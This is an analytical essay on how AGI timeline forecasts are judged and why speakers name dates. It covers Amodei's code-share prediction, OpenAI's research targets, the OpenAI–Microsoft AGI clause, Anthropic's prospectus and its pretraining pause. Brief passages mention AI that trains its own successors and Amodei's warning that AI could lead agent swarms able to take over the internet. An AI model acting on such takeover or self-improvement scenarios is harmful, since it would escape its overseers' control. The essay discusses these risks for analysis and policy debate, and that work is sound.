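Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as "the code". Code is "merged" when a team accepts it into its shared codebase.

| Reading | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production code everywhere | 20–25% | 27% | Perhaps half |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | – | Over 80% in May, over 90% in September |
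| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run only once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | – | 90% or more |

The evidence for the first row is thin. About six months after the forecast, The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and took the 20–25% figure from industry surveys. The figure for early 2026 comes from DX, a firm that studies software teams. DX asked developers how much of their merged code AI had written without major human rewrites. Its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* covers the second quarter, at more than 400 companies. Even double the earlier figure would be only 55%. Developers may misjudge their own share, but hardly by enough to turn 27% into "essentially all".

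Ryan Greenblatt thought it was charitable to read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, he used public remarks and private conversations with employees to estimate that AI wrote around 50% of merged lines of code there, and 90% on a minority of teams. One of jessicata's readers doubted that this reading was charitable, since AI might write a larger share at companies that produce a lot of routine code.

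That October, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff, asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Articles emphasized the first remark. Greenblatt blamed Amodei more than the journalists, and advised readers not to put much trust in his off-the-cuff figures.

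The figures that followed support that advice. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a claim by Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later Anthropic measured AI's share of its merged code and published a figure of "more than 80%". It explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* has the leaders' estimate in its headline and the measured figure further down.

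Anthropic seems to have passed 90% on the stricter count by September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) takes its headline figure from the company's filing for its share offering. A machine-written brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), gives the month. If both are right, reaching 90% took roughly 14 to 18 months. Amodei had predicted three to six, and Greenblatt had guessed nine to 15.

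So the forecast was wrong for the world as a whole and roughly a year early for Amodei's own company. It may have come true on time if every throwaway script counts, but that makes the forecast too easy to meet because, as jessicata pointed out, anyone can write a script that generates a huge number of lines. In the second half of the forecast, Amodei said only "may", so it can't be false, and Greenblatt noted that people often misquote it as something Amodei expected.

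Amodei has fairly complained that critics misheard his forecast. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that people had heard him say the world wouldn't need 90% of its software engineers. In March 2025 he had said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge its design. He also told Patel that 90% of lines of code was "a very weak criterion", and said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven.

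He is right that the criterion is weak. According to the brief on the filing, Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the previous quarter was eight times, and the company already thought this overstated the real gain in productivity. Even if the two figures come from different methods, a measure that can rise that much in one quarter is a poor guide to how much work gets done.

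### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of building a system with "research intern" capabilities by September 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. This system would significantly accelerate human researchers. OpenAI planned to follow it with a fully autonomous researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028.

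These were internal goals. Managers sometimes set goals they expect to miss, so a company can miss one without having misjudged anything. A company can also meet a goal by lowering the standard, and "intern" is a low standard that is easy to change, since interns range from people who fix spreadsheets to people who write publishable papers.

If the word means a junior colleague who carries out a well-described project, a rival had one first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. An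 Anthropic employee wrote that they would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had produced another piece of Claude's work in a day or two.

None of this shows that OpenAI had such a system in September. It released Astra that month, and other models had done a significant part of the supervision during Astra's training, which sounds like work an intern might do. But the target didn't include a test, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met it. Altman's August prediction to Heath of an internal AGI by the end of the year doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns a more ambitious milestone.

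The 2028 target will be somewhat easier to judge because "autonomous" rules out having people choose the problem and write the scoring rules, as people did in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI could make the target checkable by naming in advance who will assess the projects.

Jessicata's list also includes a 2025 claim by OpenAI, which expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A solution to a Millennium Prize problem is a more significant discovery, so the company was about two years too cautious, at least on mathematics.

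### Musk's next year

In 2024 Musk wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In an interview that April he said it could take up to two years, which would be April 2026. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence "may happen this year" or, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything".

In his second prediction, he moved the date from 2025 to 2026, chose a harder milestone, and went from "probably" to "for sure". Someone who has to push back a predicted date would normally be less certain of the new one, unless he had seen something new.

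jessicata judged the 2025 date "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. A defender of Musk could say that no single person knows as much law, medicine and programming as a chatbot does. On that reading the claim was arguably true when he made it, and so was hardly a prediction. If "smarter" means better at every kind of thinking, 2025 was clearly too early.

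The later claim expires on 31 December 2026, and its definition is stricter. It is false if any person can beat every AI at even one mental task. Anthropic's researchers reported a possible example in the spring. They took 127 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a good decision about what to try next, and showed the models only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the models' suggestions to the researcher's decisions about 20% of the time. (The models did much better at moments where the researcher had gone wrong.) Newer models have come out since, but in October Hassabis still put AI with the full range of human abilities two to three years away. Unless something extraordinary happens in the last weeks of the year, Musk's "for sure" will have been wrong.

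### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

Judging a claim only as right or wrong treats a near miss the same as a wild error. The AI Futures Project instead grades *AI 2027*, its own scenario from April 2025, on speed. For measures such as AI's effect on programmers' output, it compares the actual change with the change in the scenario by the same date. In August 2026 it estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

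In the sixteen months after publication, events moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They covered about 11 to 14 months of the story, which left them two to five months behind. This is impressive for a detailed scenario that many readers took for science fiction.

The project graded its own predictions, though it did list its misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI efforts by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The project dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so its August figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

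Being on pace is also weaker evidence for a scenario's ending than it seems. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster on jessicata's list, expects *AI 2027* to look about right "based on vibes" until around 2029, but he doesn't expect American GDP growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then, or labour force participation to halve.

The same arithmetic applies to Amodei's forecast. If the change he expected within three to six months took 14 to 18 months, coding at Anthropic moved at about a sixth to two-fifths of the pace he predicted.

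### Scoring a probability

When a speaker gives a probability, a collector can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 50% chance and another gave it 6%. Greenblatt inferred roughly the first probability from Anthropic's AGI date, and gave roughly the second himself.

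| Forecast | Score if the event fails to happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.88 |

A forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the chance she believes. If she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The forecaster who announced 6% has an expected score better than 0.25 as long as the true chance is below 28%, halfway between the two forecasts.

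Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time, events they give 6% happen about 6% of the time, and so on. A single result provides very little evidence of this, because the event either happens or doesn't. The forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 either way, so her score carries no information about her. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score, but even a perfectly calibrated person should expect that about once in every 17 such forecasts.

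More forecasts make it easier to judge a forecaster. If someone gives 50% to each of 20 unrelated events and no more than five happen, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 2% of the time. But nobody has made 20 unrelated AGI forecasts. Amodei's claims about code, jobs and powerful AI, for example, all depend on how quickly the same models improve, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

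Most public claims can't be scored this way because they give no probability. Of jessicata's 11 judged entries, only McLau's gives one. (The 75% in the prediction about Humanity's Last Exam is a test score.) McLau's 60% scores (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001.

This is harsh on McLau, who was off by nine months, so it may be better to ask forecasters about more than one deadline. If, to use invented numbers, he had also given 80% for the end of 2026 and the sceptic had given 5%, McLau would score 0.04 on that deadline and the sceptic 0.90. McLau's total over both deadlines would be 0.40, much better than the sceptic's 0.90.

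Amodei's forecast gave no probability, so to score it Greenblatt assumed that "three to six months" meant a 65% chance within six months. That left 35% for a miss, which is what happened. Greenblatt estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One bit is a factor of two, so by his account he would have given a miss a probability of more than 70%.

A missed date doesn't show that Amodei or Musk was insincere. Someone who sincerely gives events a 65% chance should expect about one in three not to happen. Amodei's "absolutely true" is better evidence about his candour than the missed date, because he was describing the present at a company he runs. But he corrected himself as soon as Benioff asked.

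A correct prediction does not prove that the speaker knew something, either. Marcus was right about 2025, but over a single year a person can do well by predicting that hard tasks will stay unsolved, whatever their reasons for thinking so. If AI had unmistakably reached human reasoning in 2026, von der Leyen's "next year" would have looked prescient, even though she had taken the date from three executives.

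## What speakers gain by naming a date

A track record shows how accurate a speaker has been, but not why they named an early date. Critics often call such dates marketing. The speakers usually say they believe the dates or are trying to warn people. Any of these explanations would account for early dates from company leaders, so the dates alone don't show which is correct.

### A sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, says the promise of AGI is central to how those companies attract the investment they need for ever more data and computing power. The promise also makes objections to building AI seem less important. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate because he thought people wouldn't coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On this view, more data centres are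 worth building because AGI has a better chance of solving the problem. The promise of AGI also gives governments an excuse not to deal with the effects of existing AI.

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, the dates move because they often follow funding cycles and competition between companies. AGI has to sound close enough to justify investing now, but distant enough that nobody can demand to see it yet. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up, with AGI research as an explicit purpose. A near date presumably helps with hiring too, since ambitious researchers want to work where they think AGI will be built.

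The evidence that funding moves the dates is thin. Belsunces Gonçalves lists statements by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis between 2011 and 2025, but the four men's dates would differ even if none of them had ever changed his mind. A proper test would track one speaker's date for one milestone through several funding rounds. Legg's record would fit the theory poorly, because his date has stayed at about 2028 since before DeepMind had anything to sell.

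AI Now also exaggerates what companies say. It writes that they constantly assert AGI is "months or weeks away", but the first source it cites, Altman's January 2025 blog post, gives no date for AGI. Most of the company statements tabulated earlier named dates at least a year off. AI Now makes a better point by citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey shows that the companies were unusually optimistic for the field in early 2025, but not that they were insincere.

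### A sincere belief

Company leaders see new models before the public does, and they can cite this to defend their early dates, but the advantage lasts only months. By spring 2026 anyone could use better models than Anthropic had when it predicted powerful AI by early 2027, yet the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still didn't expect AGI until around the middle of the century. If secret knowledge had caused the disagreement, most of it should have disappeared by then, so leaders and experts seem to draw different conclusions from much the same evidence.

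A forecast is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker keeps it after their incentives change. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 for months after leaving OpenAI, when he no longer had a job there to protect. That is hard to explain as a sales pitch, though he is only one person and had started a career built on forecasting AI.

Incentives can strongly influence even a sincere belief about when AGI will arrive. AI companies attract optimists, who then spend their days with like-minded colleagues and can come to believe a date that benefits them. AI Now's argument holds even if these speakers are sincere, because it is mostly about who benefits from talk of AGI, and investors may find a sincere founder more persuasive than a cynical one.

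### A warning

Some speakers name a date because they want people to prepare. Jack Clark told Congress that the government should have tests for dangerous AI before powerful AI arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman went further in November 2026 and called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each increase.

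Someone giving a warning has a good reason to choose an early date. Suppose preparing for AGI costs a government 1 unit of money, and being caught unprepared costs it 10. Preparing is worthwhile once the chance of AGI arriving is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The useful date for the government is therefore the one by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which can be years before the median. The invented forecaster from the first section would warn officials about the end of 2027, although her median was the end of 2030. This would be sensible advice, but a collector who recorded 2027 as the year she expects AGI would be wrong.

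AI Now also argues that warnings of existential risk often have the same effect as boosterism, because they make flawed systems sound all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Warnings could plausibly have this effect, and the congressional hearing where Clark spoke was officially about a race with China. But that would not show that the people giving the warnings were insincere.

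A call for limits is also strange in a sales pitch, since investors in an AI company presumably want more intelligence. But limits that every company accepts would restrain OpenAI's competitors too, so they would hurt OpenAI much less than limits it adopted alone.

### Reasons to say later, or nothing

When Legg began talking about human-level AI, fear of ridicule was the main thing that kept people from discussing it. By 2025, being held to a date was probably more embarrassing than having one. Fortune (2025) described a "vibe shift" that summer, when Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", and both the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, called it overhyped. Schmidt had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but a few months later he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI and build useful things. The two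 positions are compatible, but a collector who saw only the later remark would probably classify him as a sceptic.

Regulation gives companies another reason to be careful. A chief executive who says AGI is a year away gives legislators an argument for regulating it this year. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks companies instead use near dates to argue that governments should not interfere, and a near date can support either argument. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman warned about the dangers of AGI, while Gary Marcus, who wasn't selling AGI, said "we're not that close". Fear of regulation evidently didn't keep Altman quiet. He may have expected rules he helped write to suit OpenAI, or he may have been worried about the dangers.

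### The clause that put a price on AGI

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in whether AGI had arrived. Its terms changed several times.

| Terms | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology |
| Added in 2023 | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft had to approve | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
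| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | OpenAI's payments, Microsoft's exclusivity and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the announced terms show | Apparently nothing |

Willison records that in 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. A contract clause let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access by determining that OpenAI had reached AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, everyone laughed at the clause at the time.

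The famous $100 billion figure comes from the 2023 addition, called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board had to determine that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, but the company didn't have to earn them first. Microsoft's share of those profits was then $92 billion. Nobody can observe the profits a system could make, so any dispute between the two companies would have been about a forecast.

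By 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's approval to restructure itself, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. During the dispute, Altman suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella dismissed this as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. It normally grows by about 3%, so Nadella's test would have let Microsoft keep its rights for a long time. Each man's opinion about AGI matched his company's interest in the contract. The negotiators also considered replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence" in the clause, which would have raised the threshold even if nobody's view of the technology changed.

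OpenAI alone could declare AGI at that point, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI couldn't use this power freely. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware called the clause "a negotiating chit" and compared the threat to mutually assured destruction. The Japanese investor SoftBank was withholding $10 billion until the two companies reached an agreement, and they had until the end of the year to do so. Talking as if AGI were close kept the threat credible, but declaring AGI might have cost OpenAI the funding.

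Under the October agreement, summarised by Microsoft (2025), less depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. A panel's verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments, Microsoft's exclusivity and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to expire in 2030 anyway. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred until 2030.

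On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments run until 2030 with a cap on the total, whatever happens to its technology. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20% of revenue and notes that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it is owed. The announcement by Microsoft (2026) doesn't use the term AGI or mention the research methods, so Willison's conclusion that the clause no longer applies is very likely right but rests partly on what the announcement leaves out. Brockman said in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's conclusion.

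Tech Trenches, a programmer's newsletter, points out that Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the April deal. OpenAI had more reason to declare AGI before the deal, when a successful declaration would have ended its payments, even though the timing looks suspicious. The deal removed that benefit, but it also made casual claims safer, since nobody would take one as the start of a dispute worth billions. Siegler jokes that AGI has become a marketing term, and that OpenAI therefore loses nothing by using it.

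By then OpenAI had a different reason to sound impressive. According to Tech Trenches, it had confidentially filed for a share offering in June. The newsletter also reports that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is the company's closest test to the definition of AGI in its charter. A high score wouldn't have proved that OpenAI had reached AGI, because the tasks are much shorter than real jobs, but it would have been more relevant than a perfect score on puzzles. Tech Trenches rightly says it can't infer intent from the timing.

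### What politicians gain

Officials don't sell AI, but naming a near date can help them ask for money because it makes ordinary planning look too slow. Ursula von der Leyen named one to argue for a flexible EU budget, and scientists later wrote to ask her to withdraw the claim.

Talk of a race with a rival country can also justify spending, whether the technology is three years away or thirty. This probably helps explain why members of Congress mention China much more readily than a date for AGI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to produce general advances in AI. AI Now attributes the spending to hopes of new military capabilities, fear that Japan would dominate AI and the potential for private business, and says the programme failed even on its own terms. AI Now also argues that under both Biden and Trump the US government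 has acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI, by investing in them and choosing not to regulate them.

Naming a specific year can hurt a politician. If she says AGI will arrive in 2029, reporters will ask what she plans to do about jobs, and she may have no better answer than Ben Buchanan had when Ezra Klein asked him something similar. If 2029 passes without AGI, her opponents can quote her. If she is right but did little to prepare, she looks worse than a colleague who never raised the subject. Members of the US House face an election every two years, so even a date that sounds alarmingly close may fall after the next election and do little to help them win it.

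### How much a claim should change a reader's mind

A reader can allow for all this by asking how often people in the speaker's position would say the same thing without believing it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a chief executive believes AGI is near. If 90% of executives who believe it would say so, and 60% of those who don't would say so anyway, the chance that this one believes it, once he has said so, is

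(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The statement barely helps the reader judge whether the speaker is a believer. How much it helps depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is from a believer than from anyone else. Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The reader multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1.

A statement against the speaker's interest is much better evidence of belief than one that serves it, even though fewer believers would make it. If only 30% of believers and 5% of non-believers would make such a statement, believers are six times as likely to make it. Hearing it would then raise a reader's estimate that the speaker believes it from 50% to about 86%.

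The same figures show what silence is worth:

| Kind of statement | Believers who would make it | Others who would make it | Chance of belief if the speaker makes it | Chance if the speaker doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Against interest | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

Silence is strong evidence about a speaker's beliefs when almost everyone who thought AGI was near would say so. When an AI executive is raising money, declining to say that AGI is near is therefore more informative than saying it. Silence is only weak evidence about a politician who has nothing to gain by naming a year, which is one more reason not to count the quiet members of Congress as sceptics.

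These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of non-believers who would claim that AGI is near. If that share is 80%, the first estimate rises only to 53%. If it is 30%, the estimate rises to 75%. Much of the argument about whether company leaders are sincere is a disagreement about this share. Someone who accepts AI Now's account will put it close to 90%, which makes the statement almost useless as evidence of belief, while someone who thinks executives are mostly honest will put it far lower.

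Working out which statements go against a speaker's interest also takes some research. A technology executive who plays down AGI during an AI boom appears to be giving up easy publicity. Nadella did this in 2025, and a reader who didn't know about the contract might have given his scepticism a ratio of 6. But Microsoft stood to lose under that contract if OpenAI reached AGI, so even a ratio of 1.5 would have been too high. Actions that require a sacrifice from the speaker can be stronger evidence than statements, but they need the same check.

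### Dates that change what happens

A prediction about AGI can affect when AGI arrives, if enough people with money or power believe it. As part of a case against hype, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that confident stories about a technology that doesn't exist yet help create it by attracting investors and researchers.

Suppose AGI would take ten years at the present pace, but investors spend more when they think it is close. If they believe it is T years away, research goes 1 + 5/T times as fast. (The rule is invented, but any rule in which belief attracts money behaves in a similar way.) AGI then arrives in

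10 ÷ (1 + 5/T) years

Suppose AGI would take ten years if nobody listened to forecasts, but believing a forecast speeds up research, and earlier dates speed it up more. If everyone believes a forecast of ten years, research goes one and a half times as fast and AGI arrives in 6.7 years, so the forecast is wrong. If everyone believes five years, research goes twice as fast and AGI arrives in exactly five. Whoever forecast five years will look like an excellent forecaster, even though AGI arrived then only because people believed the forecast. A forecast of two years is still too early, because AGI would take about 2.9, but it brings AGI closer than either of the others.

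A forecast that AGI is near can also turn out wrong because people believe it. Suppose that AGI is four years away at the present pace, and that governments will halve the pace if they come to believe it is five years away or less. If a forecaster says "four years" and is believed, AGI will take eight. If she says "eight years" and is believed, governments won't slow the pace and AGI will arrive in four. Any date she publishes will be wrong if people believe it. She could avoid this by giving a separate date for each policy, as Kokotajlo's team in effect began to do in August 2026 when it said that its dates assumed no deliberate slowdown.

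Few speakers can influence whether their own forecast comes true. A backbench legislator's date changes nothing, and even von der Leyen's probably had little effect on research in California. The heads of the leading companies do have this influence, because they decide how much to spend and when to stop. When OpenAI set a target of an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, it was partly predicting its own behaviour. If companies took Altman's and Brockman's forecasts of superintelligence seriously and adopted the limits both men asked for in November, those limits could make the forecasts wrong.

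Anyone whose date passes without AGI could say that the warning made people slow down. A collector should accept this only if somebody did slow down, by about enough to explain the miss and at the stage the forecast covered. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed the release of Astra to add safety tests. That delay would excuse a missed forecast of when the public could use the model, but not of when the company would have it, because the model already existed.

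## What conduct adds to stated dates

A company that stakes its own money on AGI arriving soon gives better evidence of its beliefs than one whose chief executive only talks about it. But most of what AI companies, investors and governments do would make sense under a wide range of dates, and some of it would make sense if AGI never arrived.

### Spending on data centres

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering and disclosed $750 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion and expected Anthropic to need more. Axios reported in June, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

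Even if these sums are a bet on AGI, they don't show how likely executives think it is. Suppose that 100 spent on data centres now returns 1,000 if AGI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise. The expected return is 150 for an executive who thinks the chance is 15%, and 600 for one who thinks it is 60%. Both should build, and so should anyone who puts the chance above 10%. The real threshold is probably lower, because a data centre is still useful if AGI is late. If the owner could then get back 50 from ordinary customers, the break-even chance would be about 5%.

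The executive at 60% should want to build more, so the amount built might still be evidence about the date. In an early 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei explained why this evidence is weaker than one might hope. His "hunch" was that powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027, and he gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. Patel asked why, in that case, he wasn't buying far more computing power.

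Amodei answered that he has to order data centres a year or two before he needs them, and said, "If you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves." Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, so two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. If he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion and revenue grew only fivefold a year, he would have $250 billion coming in and be unable to pay.

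So the worst case he wants to survive limits his spending more than the date he thinks most likely does. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecasts, for example, differed far more in their 90% dates than in their medians. If each ran a company and insisted on a 90% chance of staying solvent, they could sign very different contracts.

Patel told Amodei that his purchases looked compatible with the view that AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said that wasn't his view, and that he found it hard to see how annual revenue wouldn't reach the trillions before 2030. He may well believe that, but his reply is another statement, and Patel had asked about the spending because he wanted better evidence than statements.

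Anthropic's commitments don't require a belief in AGI either. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year, up 45% in three months. If the company had to pay $750 billion in equal annual amounts over five years (an invented schedule), it would owe $150 billion a year, a little over twice its revenue. If revenue kept growing 45% a quarter, it would reach that level in about seven months. An executive who thought AGI was impossible could sign those contracts if she expected customers to keep buying coding tools.

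The commitments do rule out a private belief that the boom is about to end, because nobody would accept their terms just to appear confident. Mills reports that some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so executives have to be more careful there than on a podcast. The table compares some public statements by Anthropic's leaders with the filing.

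| Subject | Leaders in public | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Pace | Amodei, September 2026: within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| AI that builds AI | Co-founder Jack Clark, May 2026: over 60% chance by the end of 2028 that a model fully trains its successor | By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan |

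*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) is the source for the entries on danger. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's September warning, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Clark's forecast. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the passage about acceleration.

The leaders give numbers and deadlines, while the warnings that Mills and Carpenter picked out of the filing contain neither. US law normally protects companies from lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A lawyer would therefore strike out "powerful AI by 2027" whether or not the client believed it, so the missing year is almost no evidence about what the client believes (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

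Clark's own record suggests that whether someone states a date depends more on the setting than on what they believe. In May he gave Axios a probability and a year. In June he co-wrote Anthropic's page about AI that builds itself. He probably still held the same opinion, but the page's timeline dates "closing the loop", the stage at which AI trains its own successors, as "20XX?".

Readers also disagree about how alarming the filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both can be right, because Mills is comparing the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. The length of the warnings is weak evidence of how alarming they are. Anthropic's risk section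 has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400.

Disclosing a risk in a prospectus protects a company if the risk comes true, so lawyers tend to list everything, and such a warning isn't quite a statement against interest either. The most informative line may be Anthropic's admission, quoted by Nolan, that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". That claim is about the present, and former employees could contradict it. It is good evidence that people at Anthropic take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show when they expect it.

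### Holding back

If executives give up something valuable because they think dangerous AI is close, that ought to be better evidence than a warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, argues for slowing AI down and describes steps Anthropic had already taken alone. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make better ones.

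Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put these steps through his team's model of AI progress:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

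He estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the training run will use whatever the researchers learn.

On these estimates, the delay makes almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. What it shows about Anthropic's beliefs also depends on what the company gave up. Customers may get the next model weeks late, and some may buy from OpenAI instead. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which sounds like a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

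Some of the cost falls on other people, though. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so investors who dislike a delay can't easily punish the people who ordered it. Restraint may also benefit the company if it wins over legislators or safety-minded recruits. Amodei openly says that responsible practices attract talent. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't pace itself alone. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that it had begun to, at least on a small scale.

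The delay counts against the theory that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing, because a company interested only in marketing would have published the essay and done nothing more. It is much weaker evidence of when Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive. Better security makes sense if someone might steal Anthropic's current models, and the company might reasonably take the same precautions if it gave powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years.

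It also helps to check what an act of restraint involved. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to go public. In November, Amodei wrote that he "continue[d] to think" that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. Recording both as evidence that Anthropic wants a pause would misclassify at least one of them.

In July 2026, before Amodei acted, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many AI company employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so the letter appears to go against their interest. It is also a sign that worry about AI that builds AI extends well beyond a few chief executives.

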